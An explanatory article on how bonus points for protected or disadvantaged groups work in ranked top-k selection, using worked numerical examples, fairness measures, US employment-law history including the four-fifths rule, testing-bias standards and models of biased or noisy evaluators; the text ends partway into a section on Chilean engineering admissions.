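# Bonus points for protected groups in ranked selection: how they work, when they remove disparity, and what can go wrong

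## How a group bonus changes who is selected

A group bonus is a fixed number of points that a selector adds to the score of every member of a given group before choosing the highest scorers. Schools and universities use such bonuses to give more places to groups whose members tend to rank lower. Paris, for example, has added points for disadvantaged pupils applying to its high schools. *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (Gale and Marian, 2023) discusses this scheme. Some bonuses go to a protected group, which is one defined by a trait that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex or disability. Others, like the Paris points, are based only on disadvantage. Both kinds are calculated the same way, but different legal rules apply to them.

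### Scores, ranks and the cut-off

A bonus modifies ranked selection, which computer scientists call top-k selection. The selector scores all the candidates, ranks them, and takes the k highest. The score can come from an exam, a panel of interviewers, a formula or an AI model that predicts job performance. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) examines a sought-after engineering degree in Chile. The engineering school weighted mathematics at 45%, high-school grades at 30%, natural science at 15% and language at 10%, then admitted applicants from the top of the list.

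The selection fraction, θ, is the share of all candidates who win places. If 500 people apply for 50 places, θ is 0.1. The cut-off is the lowest score, after any bonus, that wins a place. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who win places. Since θ is a weighted average of the groups' selection rates, it lies between the highest and lowest rates.

In ranked selection, one candidate's outcome depends on everyone else's, because the cut-off falls wherever the places run out. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, treat this dependence as the main difference between ranking people and classifying them one at a time. On a driving test, by contrast, anyone who reaches the pass mark gets a license, however many other people reach it too.

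### Ten candidates for five places

Suppose ten people compete for five places, so θ is 0.5. Group A has six candidates, with scores of 92, 88, 85, 81, 76 and 70. Group B has four, with scores of 83, 78, 73 and 66. With no bonus, the five highest scores are 92, 88, 85, 83 and 81, so the cut-off is 81. The selection rate is 67% for A (four of six) and 25% for B (one of four).

Adding 6 points to every B score gives B's candidates 89, 84, 79 and 72. Six people would now clear the old cut-off of 81, but there are only five places, so the cut-off rises to 84. The A candidate with 81 loses a place to the B candidate whose score rose from 78 to 84. When the number of places is fixed, each person selected because of a bonus displaces someone else.

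A group bonus almost entirely affects people near the cut-off. It doesn't change the order within either group, because every B candidate gets the same 6 points and the A scores stay the same. Of the 24 pairs that match an A candidate with a B candidate, the bonus reverses the order in five. In four of those, both candidates are selected or both are rejected, with or without the bonus. In the fifth, the B candidate with 78 overtakes the A candidate with 81 and is selected instead. The B candidate with 83 would have been selected without the bonus, and those with 73 and 66 are rejected even with it.

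In this pool, any bonus above 3 and below 12 points selects the same five people, three of six from A and two of four from B. Both selection rates are 50%, which is parity. The B candidate with 78 needs more than 3 points to pass 81, and the next one, with 73, needs more than 12 to pass 85. At exactly 3 or 12 points, two candidates tie and the tie-breaking rule decides. A bonus of 13 raises the B candidate with 73 to 86, ahead of the A candidate with 85. The selection is then two of six from A and three of four from B, which is a reverse disparity. Above 22 points, all four B candidates get in, and the only A candidate selected is the one with 92.

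Mathioudakis and colleagues show that this pattern is general. As the bonus grows, the favored group's selection rate never falls and the other group's never rises, so the gap closes and then opens in the other direction. In a large pool, where many people have nearly the same score, the range of bonuses that gives parity shrinks toward a single value. That value is the difference between the two groups' cutoff scores, where each group's cutoff is the score that a fraction θ of its members exceed.

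### Measuring the disparity

Different ways of measuring the gap give very different figures. The table applies the common ones to the ten candidates. Its last column gives the five winners' average score before any bonus, a rough measure of utility (the quality of the selected set) for a selector who trusts the scores.

| Bonus for B | Winners from A | Winners from B | Cut-off | B's rate minus A's rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | B's share of places minus its share of candidates | Winners' average raw score |
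|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 81 | −42 points | 0.38 | −20 points | 85.8 |
| 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 84 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 85.2 |
| 13 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 86 | +42 points | 0.44 | +20 points | 82.8 |

Mathioudakis and colleagues measure the difference in selection rates, which they call demographic disparity. They subtract the selection rate of everyone outside the group from the group's rate, so a negative number means that the group is selected at a lower rate.

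The ratio of rates divides the lower rate by the higher one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a similar measure called the disparate impact ratio, in which the disadvantaged group's rate is always the numerator.

The remaining measure compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of all candidates. B supplies 40% of the candidates but, with no bonus, only 20% of the winners, so the gap is 20 points. Gale and Marian, who use this measure, point out that it equals the fraction of the selected set that would have to change for parity. Here that is 20% of five places, or one place, which passes from the candidate with 81 to the one with 78. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) also describes fair selection in terms of proportional representation among the winners.

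All of these measures reach parity together, but away from parity they can differ widely, particularly when places are scarce. If 600 candidates from A and 400 from B compete for 50 jobs, and 35 go to A and 15 to B, the selection rates are 5.8% and 3.8%. The rates differ by only 2 points, but their ratio is 0.64, and B's share of the jobs is 10 points below its share of the candidates. The gap in shares equals the gap in rates multiplied by p(1 − p)/θ, where p is the group's share of all candidates and θ is the selection fraction, so a small θ makes the multiplier large. A reported disparity of 2 points therefore means little without the measure and the selection fraction.

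### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). This threshold is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, adopted with other agencies in 1978. In the ten-candidate example, the ratio with no bonus is 0.38, far below the threshold. With a bonus of 13 it is 0.44, still below it, but group A now has the lower rate.

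The four-fifths rule is crude in small pools. If the same ten candidates compete for three places instead of five, no outcome can satisfy it. The nearest is two winners from A and one from B, which gives rates of 33% and 25% and a ratio of 0.75. A low ratio can also arise by chance alone. If the five winners were drawn at random, B would get one place or none about 26% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which Raghavan and Kim discuss in their article on the limits of the four-fifths rule, makes this kind of calculation.

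Raghavan and Kim also object to how software developers use such tests. Courts apply them after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves closer scrutiny, while developers who adopt them as fairness metrics use them in advance as targets for the model. A bonus set to meet such a target could, in a large enough pool, raise the ratio of selection rates to 0.81, which clears the threshold but still leaves one group's selection rate almost a fifth lower than the other's.

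The four-fifths rule's official standing changed in 2026. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of the law. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. On December 8 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports the vote. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and did not intend it to bind other agencies.

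The impact ratio is also used outside the federal rule. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, and Barach notes that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios.

### Parity and equal error rates

Parity depends only on who wins places, not on who would have done well in them. Other measures compare the selector's mistakes across groups. The true positive rate is the share who win places among people who would have succeeded, and Barach's equal opportunity difference is one group's true positive rate minus the other's. The false positive rate is the same share among people who would have failed. A selector has equal error rates when both rates match across the groups.

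Suppose that exactly five of the ten candidates would succeed: the A candidates with 92, 88, 85 and 81, and the B candidate with 83. With no bonus, the selector picks those five. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so their error rates are equal even though their selection rates are 42 percentage points apart. A 6-point bonus makes the selection rates equal but the error rates unequal, because A's true positive rate drops to 75% while B's stays at 100%.

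Suppose instead that the B candidate with 78 would succeed and the A candidate with 81 would fail. With no bonus, the true positive rate is 50% for B and 100% for A. The same 6-point bonus raises B's rate to 100% and also equalizes the selection rates, because it selects exactly the half of each group that would succeed.

A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times the share of its members who would succeed, plus its false positive rate times the share who would fail. If the error rates match across groups but the shares who would succeed differ, the selection rates must differ too, unless the selector does no better than a lottery. So whether a bonus corrects errors or adds them depends on the share of each group who would succeed, which selectors can't determine from the scores alone. As Mathioudakis and colleagues stress, selectors in practice also observe the later performance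 of only the people they admit. Gale and Marian aim for parity partly for this reason, since it requires no assumption about where the bias comes from.

### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

US discrimination law has two main theories of employer liability, disparate impact and disparate treatment. A group bonus can reduce disparate impact but may itself be disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule selects one protected group much less often, even if nobody intended that result. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, said in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that an employer is in unlawful territory once the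 trait motivates a decision "in whole or in part".

Suppose A and B are racial groups and the five places are jobs. With no bonus, every candidate faces the same test and cut-off, and the complaint would come from group B, because one in four of its candidates is selected, compared with four in six from group A, on a test that may not measure what the job needs. The 6-point bonus removes that complaint, but now the complaint comes from the group A candidate who scored 81 and lost to a group B candidate who scored 78 before the bonus. With the same answers, the group A candidate would have been selected if they had been in group B. The bonus reduces disparate impact by using an explicit group rule, which is disparate treatment. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) warns that fairness adjustments made after scoring can amount to different criteria for different groups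 and might bring a legal challenge.

People disagree about how serious the conflict is. The Justice Department holds that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, because an employer who is liable for unequal numbers has a motive to even them out by race. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that it is sensible to ask whether any screening device, including an AI model that scores résumés, measures what the job requires. On her account, an employer with unequal results can check the test and replace it if it fails, without using a group rule.

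Employers can still be held liable for disparate impact for now, because the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, as *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A 6-point racial bonus on a hiring test would violate that provision even though it produces parity. The provision does not cover school admissions or mention income.

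## Finding out what the score gap means

A 6-point bonus gives parity among the ten candidates whatever caused the gap between groups A and B, but whether it makes the five winners better or worse depends on the cause. If the test understates every B candidate by 6 points, perhaps because it rewards expensive coaching that makes no difference to later work, the B candidate who scored 78 should have scored 84. Choosing that person over the A candidate who scored 81 then raises the winners' true average from 87.0 to 87.6. If the scores are accurate and B's candidates have had less preparation, the same swap lowers the average from 85.8 to 85.2. If the test understates B by exactly 3 points, the swap doesn't change the true average.

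Whether a score is biased also depends on what the selector wants it to measure, since a score can understate a pupil's potential and still accurately reflect what the pupil can do in the first week of class. New York City's specialized high schools admit pupils solely on an entrance test. In *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared the 2016–17 scores of pupils whom the city classes as disadvantaged, mostly on economic criteria, with everyone else's. Adding 49 points to each disadvantaged pupil's score made the two distributions line up closely. The researchers treat the gap as bias because they assume that innate ability doesn't differ between richer and poorer pupils. Yet they argue for tutoring before the test instead of points at admission, partly because points do nothing to prepare a pupil for the school.

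### Cleary, Thorndike and Darlington

Psychologists who study testing took up the problem after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, proposed the method for detecting bias that most of them still use. The researcher fits a regression line that predicts people's later performance, such as their college grades, from their test scores. If members of one group consistently do better than the line predicts, the test counts as biased against them. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT over-predicted Black students' grades.

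When a test does under-predict a group's performance, Cleary's method also gives the size of the correction. In *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, Nancy Cole works through a case in which minority applicants score one standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) lower on average but perform just as well later. A minority applicant with a given score then has the same predicted performance as a majority applicant who scored one SD higher. Giving minority applicants a bonus of one SD makes equal scores predict equal performance, and it improves the selection.

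Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that, because tests predict performance imperfectly, a test could pass Cleary's check and still reject too many members of the lower-scoring group. If one regression line fits both groups and the correlation between score and performance is 0.5, a gap of one SD in scores corresponds to a gap of only half an SD in performance. Ranking strictly by score therefore penalizes the lower-scoring group for the whole test gap, though its gap in job performance is only half as large. Thorndike wanted selection rates to be proportional to success rates, so if 50% of one group and 80% of the other would succeed, the selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

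In the same year, Richard Darlington showed that the two standards agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if performance is uncorrelated with group membership. Cole added another standard, equal true positive rates, which she called equal opportunity.

Darlington proposed that selectors stop looking for a purely statistical answer and decide how much later performance, k, they would give up to select a minority candidate. They would then choose the people with the highest predicted value of Y − kC, where Y is later performance and C is 0 for minority candidates and 1 for everyone else. When k is zero, this is Cleary's rule. When k is above zero and one regression line fits both groups, the rule is the same as adding a group bonus of k divided by the line's slope to every minority candidate's score.

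Cole compared these rules on one invented set of 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places, so θ is 0.2. Minority scores average one SD lower, the same regression line fits both groups, and 31% of minority applicants would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. The last column below gives the difference between each rule's two cut-offs as a bonus.

| Rule | Minority selection rate | Majority selection rate | Equivalent bonus |
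|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (highest predicted performance) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0 |
| Thorndike (selection matches success) | 13.3% | 21.6% | 0.67 SD |
| Cole (equal chance for those who would succeed) | 16.4% | 20.9% | 0.83 SD |
| Darlington (k set at half an SD of performance) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 SD |

Every row has the same applicants and a test that is unbiased by Cleary's definition, so the bonus ranges from nothing to a full SD only because the standards of fairness differ. In Cole's examples, her rule lowered the quality of selectees modestly. The largest drop she reports is from 88% of selectees succeeding under a rule that selects on predicted success to 81% under her own, in a case with a less favorable pattern of scores than this one.

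Every bonus implies a value of k, whether or not the selector states it, so Cole's complaint that Darlington's rule puts a value on group membership ahead of performance applies to any bonus. The implied k is the bonus multiplied by the slope of the regression line. A one-SD bonus on a test with a slope of 0.5 means accepting half an SD less in predicted performance. On a test with a slope of 0.2, the same bonus gives up only a fifth of an SD, because the scores predict performance less well.

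### The General Aptitude Test Battery

In 1981 the US Employment Service began using a correction of this kind. State job offices gave applicants the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of cognitive, perceptual and manual tests, and sent the highest scorers to employers. The Service told the offices to use within-group norming, which replaces each raw score with the applicant's percentile within their own group (Black, Hispanic or other). For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70. When both groups' scores have the same spread, this amounts to a bonus equal to the gap between the group averages.

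Employers received the percentiles without being told the applicant's group, and applicants didn't know that the percentiles compared them only with their own group. *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a Virginia man whose handout said the percentiles compared him with people nationwide. The Justice Department came to regard the practice as illegal discrimination, while the Labor Department defended it. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* discusses this disagreement. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the test and the adjustment in the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989).

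The committee estimated the test's validity, meaning its correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance, at about 0.3 on average. At that level, someone who outscores only 16% of test-takers still has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker. The committee then ran Cleary's test on 72 jobs, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter of the study, reports an average correlation of 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. If anything, a single regression line for both groups slightly over-predicted Black workers' ratings, by a median of 0.13 SD for a worker with the average Black score.

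Supervisors' ratings may be biased, which would undermine this result. One review that the committee cites found that white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, while Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. Another found that racial gaps in objective measures, such as output and accidents, were almost the same size as those in ratings, so supervisors' prejudice probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

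By Cleary's standard, the test gave no reason for a bonus. The committee recommended one anyway, because the test's mistakes fell more heavily on minority applicants. Its example is a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters already on the job. The committee classed each carpenter as good or poor and as passing or failing the test. Of the good carpenters, 8 of the 16 Black workers failed the test, compared with 11 of the 71 white workers. But the test also over-predicted Black carpenters' performance, since 5 of the 13 Black workers who passed were poor carpenters, compared with 9 of the 69 white workers who passed.

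The committee stressed that race itself doesn't cause this pattern. An imperfect test rejects some capable people who score low and accepts some weak people who score high, and a group with a lower average has a larger share of its people in the low range. In another chapter, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the National Academies committee works out the bonus that would offset this effect. If m is the gap between average scores and r is the test's validity, minority workers who perform equally well score lower on average by (1 − r²)m, so the bonus is that size. With r at 0.3 and m at one SD, it is 0.91 SD, nearly the whole gap, and with a perfect test it would be zero.

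The committee also estimated how much norming within groups would weaken the correlation between the ranking and job performance. It assumed a validity of 0.2, a score gap of 0.9 SD, and job offices that referred the top 20% of majority applicants. Ranking by raw score would then refer 4% of minority applicants, and norming within groups would refer 20%. Norming would lower the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if the test over-predicts minority performance, as the 72 studies suggest. The committee considered the smaller loss trivial when employers take one applicant in three, but more serious when they take one in ten or twenty.

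The Service had probably also set the adjustment too high, because it pooled workers from different jobs before taking the difference between group averages. In the committee's example, the gap was 6 points within each of two jobs but 7 points when the jobs were pooled, because the groups were unevenly spread across them. The committee wanted the gap measured among applicants for the same job and then averaged. It also said that not telling applicants about the separate norms was deceptive. Congress banned the adjustment in 1991.

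### When evaluators mark one group down

When a panel rather than a standardized test produces the scores, the panel may be the source of the error. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a hiring committee that unconsciously discounts one group. Candidates' true potentials come from the same distribution in both groups. The committee sees the majority's potentials correctly but divides those of the affected group by a bias factor β > 1. It then shortlists the candidates with the highest perceived potential.

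They analyze a correction called the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 for hiring head coaches. It requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate, which reserves one place on the shortlist. If the committee would otherwise have shortlisted only majority candidates, the rule replaces the weakest of them with the best affected candidate. Quality rises on average only when β exceeds a threshold, which depends on the relative sizes of the groups and on how much the very best candidates stand out from the rest.

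The threshold can be very high. Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula gives its value for a shortlist of two, with a distribution in which doubling the bar leaves a quarter as many people above it. When the groups are the same size, the rule raises expected quality once β passes about 1.85. With 30 affected candidates for every 100 others, β has to be nearly 9. With fewer than 25 for every 100, the rule lowers expected quality even if the committee ranks every majority candidate above every affected one, because the best of a small group is likely to be weaker than the second-best of a large one. When the top candidates are further ahead of the rest, the rule can raise expected quality for smaller groups.

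These thresholds apply to a crude method. Someone who knew β could multiply the affected scores by it and recover the true ranking, which could never lower quality in this model. A fixed bonus also recovers the true ranking if the bias is additive, meaning that evaluators take the same number of points off everyone in the group. If they take off 10 points, adding 10 restores every score.

A fixed bonus can correct a multiplicative bias at only one point on the scale. Suppose β is 1.25, so that evaluators see a true score of 100 as 80. A bonus of 20 corrects that score, but it raises a true 75, seen as 60, to 80, and a true 125, seen as 100, to only 120. If the true cut-off happens to be 100, the bonus still selects exactly the right people, because it puts everyone in the group on the correct side of the cut-off. If the number of places changes, the cut-off moves and the bonus is wrong. The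 strongest members of the group also remain too low in the ranking, which matters if rank decides who gets the best job or school.

Score data may not show which kind of bias is present. In the New York data, dividing disadvantaged pupils' scores by 0.88 closed the gap about as well as adding 49 points did. The two corrections agree at a score of about 359, but at 500 the division adds 68 points, so a flat 49-point bonus would be too small for high scorers if the bias were multiplicative. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends the multiplicative model to people who belong to two affected groups and face both discounts. If each discount divides scores by 1.25, a true score of 100 becomes 64. Adding 20 points for each group, which would correct either discount alone, would then raise the score to 104.

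### When one group's scores are noisier

Groups can also be selected at different rates when evaluators don't mark either group down. Evaluators may judge one group less precisely, for example because they have seen few candidates like them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues) models each score as true quality, minus any bias, plus random noise whose size depends on the group.

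Suppose two equally large groups are equally good and both average 100 on the test. The precisely measured group's scores have an SD of 10, and noise widens the other group's SD to 20. If the cut-off is 120, about 16% of the noisily measured group and 2% of the other get in, so θ is 0.09. If the cut-off is 80, the rates are 84% and 98%, and θ is 0.91. The gap in selection rates has reversed although no one's score has changed. In this simplest case, the noisily measured group has the higher selection rate when θ is below one half and the lower rate when θ is above one half. The group that needs a bonus for parity therefore also depends on θ. At a θ of 0.1 the precisely measured group would need about 13 points, and at 0.9 the other group would.

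A difference in averages moves the crossover. If the noisily measured group also scores 5 points lower on average, the rates cross at a θ of 0.31, so that group is over-represented in the top 10% and under-represented in the top 40%. When the groups' spreads differ, closing the gap in averages may not close the gap in selection rates. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline of a 1994 review by Sackett and Wilk, notes that disparity can persist after a bonus if the lower-scoring group's scores have a smaller spread.

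The effect of parity on quality depends on whether the selector knows about the noise. When places are scarce, a selector who ranks everyone by raw score picks too many lucky people from the noisily measured group. Emelianov and colleagues prove that in the simplest case, imposing parity on this selector raises average quality at every θ except one half, where it changes nothing. In simulations with differently shaped distributions of quality, parity raised average quality by up to 60% and never lowered it by more than 0.1%.

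A selector who knows how noisy each group's scores are can do better by pulling each score toward its group's average. Suppose true quality has an SD of 8 in both groups of the example. A score of 140 from the noisily measured group and a score of 110 from the other then both give a best estimate of 106.4. With few places, this selector chooses mostly from the precisely measured group, and parity lowers expected quality. Parity can also lower expected quality for a selector who uses raw scores if one group faces bias as well as noise. If the 5-point deficit above came entirely from bias, this would happen at some values of θ between 0.31 and 0.5.

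### The data each diagnosis needs

Cleary's test needs scores and later performance for many people in both groups. The aptitude battery committee found that single studies with at least 50 workers from each group per job were still too small to detect most differences in slope. Thorndike's and Cole's standards also need a definition of success and an estimate of how many applicants in each group would meet it. Darlington's k can't be determined from data.

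Kleinberg and Raghavan estimate β from past choices without any performance data. Suppose a firm hires one person a year for 20 years, and each year's applicants include one affected person for every four others. With no bias, it should hire about four affected people. If it has hired only one, their method gives a β of about 2.2, under the same distribution of talent as before. If exceptional candidates stand out less, the estimate is about 1.5. An unbiased firm would still hire one or none about 7% of the time. The method also assumes that the groups are equally good, so it would count any real difference in preparation as bias.

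The spread of scores alone can't show that one group is measured with more noise. As Emelianov and colleagues note, a group's scores may vary more because the measurement is noisier or because its members differ more in ability. Testing the same people twice would help separate the two, since noise changes between sittings and ability mostly doesn't.

Every method that uses later performance is weakened by having no outcomes for rejected applicants, because the people chosen are not typical of all applicants. Someone hired despite a low test score probably impressed the employer in another way, so low scorers who were hired tend to be better workers than low scorers among all applicants, and the test looks less useful than it is. If selectors demanded more from one group, this distortion also differs by group, and a difference between the groups' regression lines can come from the old hiring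 rule rather than the test. The committee's 72 studies covered only workers already in the jobs. When the committee applied within-group norming to their data, with cut-offs that accepted half the nonminority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%. It could not tell whether applicants would show the same result.

The quality of the people hired also doesn't reliably show how biased the selector was. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two university departments that each interview one affected and one majority candidate a year, with qualities drawn at random from 1, 5, 9 and 13. The first department hires the affected candidate only if that person is more than twice as good as the majority candidate, and the second only if more than three times as good. The second department's affected hires have an average quality of 9, compared with 10 at the first, even though they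 had to clear a higher bar.

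## Calculating the bonus for one group and one cut-off

A selector who wants parity can calculate the bonus using only the two groups' scores and the selection fraction, θ, without data on later performance.

### The quantile rule

In a large pool, the parity bonus is the gap between the two groups' own cut-offs, which statisticians call the (1 − θ) quantiles of their scores. If θ is 0.1, a group's quantile is the score at which its top tenth begins. With h for the quantile of the advantaged group, A, and g for that of the disadvantaged group, B, the bonus that Mathioudakis and colleagues derive is

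b = h − g

Their paper's formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the bonus negative, but the surrounding reasoning requires the order used here.

To see why the rule works, suppose the selector adds b = h − g to every B score and sets the cut-off at h. By the definition of h, a fraction θ of group A scores above it. A member of B clears the cut-off if their raw score is above g, which is true of a fraction θ of group B. Both groups, and therefore the whole pool, have a selection rate of θ. This exactly fills the places, so the cut-off does fall at h.

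A larger bonus raises the cut-off, but by less than the increase in the bonus. If the cut-off stayed the same, more members of B would clear it and there would be too many winners. If it rose by the full increase, B would have the same winners as before but A would have fewer, leaving places empty. The cut-off therefore rises by an amount in between, which gives B more winners and A fewer. As a result, the disparity shrinks until the bonus reaches b and then grows in the other direction.

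In a small pool, a range of scores can serve as a group's quantile. Among the ten candidates, any score between 81 and 85 separates the top half of A from the bottom half, and any score between 73 and 78 does the same for B. This is why any bonus between 3 and 12 points gave parity.

### An example with normal scores

Suppose both groups' scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Group A has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10. Group B, which makes up 30% of the candidates, has a mean of 64 and an SD of 8. The selector takes the top 10%.

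In a normal distribution, each quantile is the mean plus z SDs, where z depends only on θ and is 1.28 for the top 10%. The rule then becomes

b = (70 − 64) + z × (10 − 8) = 6 + 2z

which is 8.6 points when z is 1.28. The table shows the results of this bonus and three others. The last column gives the winners' average score before any bonus.

| Bonus for B | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Cut-off | B's share of places | Winners' average raw score |
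|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6% | 1.7% | 81.0 | 5% | 85.95 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 6.6% | 82.0 | 20% | 85.44 |
| 8.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 82.8 | 30% | 84.70 |
| 12 | 7.8% | 15.2% | 84.2 | 46% | 83.08 |

Of the 8.6 bonus points, 6 close the gap between the groups' means and 2.6 make up for the difference in spread. A bonus of only 6 points would make the averages equal but leave A's selection rate well above B's. The winners come from the top of the distribution, and because A's scores are more spread out, more of its members are far above the average.

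### The cost in utility

Each increase in the bonus replaces a few A candidates at the cut-off with B candidates who have the same total score. Because b points of each B candidate's total are bonus, their raw score is b points lower than that of the A candidate they replace. The first few bonus points therefore barely reduce the combined raw score of the people selected, but each later swap reduces it by more than the one before.

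In the example, the 8.6-point bonus changes who gets a quarter of the places. The people who lose those places have an average raw score of 81.9, and the people who gain them average 76.9. A five-point difference across a quarter of the places lowers the winners' average raw score by about 1.25 points. Hertweck, Castillo and Mathioudakis (2022) prove in *Designing Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty* that a bonus of b points can never lower this average by more than b. The loss is usually much smaller than b, because most winners would have won without the bonus and the first swaps are between people with nearly equal raw scores.

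Mathioudakis and colleagues combine the two aims by maximizing utility minus λ times the size of the disparity, where λ is the amount of utility the designer would give up to remove one unit of disparity. Raising the bonus as far as the parity bonus, b, lowers both utility and disparity. Raising it further keeps lowering utility but increases the disparity again. The best bonus is therefore between zero and b, whatever the value of λ, and the researchers look for it by trying evenly spaced bonuses in that range.

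If utility is the winners' average raw score, the score lost in each swap also determines the best bonus. It is λθ/(p(1 − p)), where p is B's share of the candidates, or the parity bonus if that is smaller. In the example, a designer willing to lose 0.1 points of average score to narrow the gap in selection rates by one percentage point would choose a bonus of 4.8 points. One willing to lose 0.18 points or more would choose the parity bonus of 8.6 points.

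This argument assumes that equal scores predict equal performance in both groups. If the test scores every B candidate 10 points too low, each swap improves the winners' true quality until the bonus reaches 10, which is past parity in the example. A designer who cared mostly about utility would then have a reason to go past parity. Mathioudakis and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the scores contain all the available information about later performance. They acknowledge that students who overcame a disadvantage might do better than their scores suggest, but they leave this possibility out, partly for simplicity and partly because a long-established admission system has had years to adjust its scores to predict performance.

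### When one bonus works at every cut-off

In the example, the parity bonus is 6 + 2z, so it depends on how selective the process is.

| Selection fraction (θ) | z | Parity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.05 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 8.6 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 6.0 |
| 70% | −0.52 | 5.0 |

A single bonus gives parity at every cut-off only if h − g is the same for every θ, which requires the two groups' score distributions to differ only by a constant shift. For normal scores, this means the SDs must be equal. If both groups in the example had an SD of 10, a 6-point bonus would give parity at any θ. If the distributions differ in any other way, a bonus set for one cut-off is too large or too small at some others.

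A designer can check this condition by calculating h − g at several values of θ. If the results are similar, the choice of cut-off matters little. New York's entrance-test scores nearly meet the condition, since a 49-point shift almost aligned the two groups. A proportional correction fitted about as well.

The example treats the two distributions as known exactly. If a designer instead estimated h and g from one pool of 1,000 such candidates, the bonus at θ = 0.1 would have a standard error of about 1 point, because only 30 members of B and 70 of A are above the quantiles.

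### Coarse scores, ties and ceilings

The proof also assumes that scores vary continuously, so that a slightly larger bonus always changes the result slightly, but real scores come in steps. Suppose the scores in the example are whole numbers, 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and the bonus is 9 points. About 90 candidates then score above 83, and 19 tie at 83 for the last 10 places. If the tie-breaking rule favors B, the selection rates are 11.8% for B and 9.2% for A. If it favors A, they are 9.5% for B and 10.2% for A.

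If scores are very coarse, every possible bonus may leave a large disparity. Suppose interviewers grade 100 candidates from each group from 1 to 5, and there are 30 places. Ten A candidates and four B candidates get a 5, while 30 A candidates and 16 B candidates get a 4. With no bonus, the 46 people who got a 4 draw lots for the 16 places left, and the expected selection rates are 20.4% for A and 9.6% for B. A bonus of half a point puts every B candidate with a 4 ahead of every A candidate with a 4, so B candidates take all 16 places and the rates become 10% for A and 20% for B. Every bonus above 0 and below 2 points selects the same 30 people, so the disparity jumps from about 11 percentage points in favor of A to 10 in favor of B. To get a result in between, the selector would need a finer score or a lottery that favors B by a set amount.

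A maximum score can create a large tie at the top. Suppose that 700 people from A and 300 from B take a test for 100 places, and that 105 from A and 15 from B get the maximum of 100. With no bonus, these 120 people draw lots for the places, so the expected selection rates are 12.5% for A and 4.2% for B. A bonus slightly larger than 100 − g lifts 30 B candidates above everyone in A. The remaining places go by lottery to 70 of A's 105 perfect scorers, which produces parity at 10%.

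If the selector also caps the total at 100 after adding the bonus, B candidates can at best tie with the A candidates who scored 100. Parity then requires a bonus that lifts 15% of B to the cap, matching the 15% of A already there, and the selector must fill every place by lottery among the tied candidates.

### Bonuses for a Chilean engineering degree

Mathioudakis and colleagues tried their rule on two sets of records from the Chilean engineering degree. The first covers about 3,500 people who took the national tests in 2017 and listed the degree among their preferences. The second covers about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014 and includes their first-year university grades.

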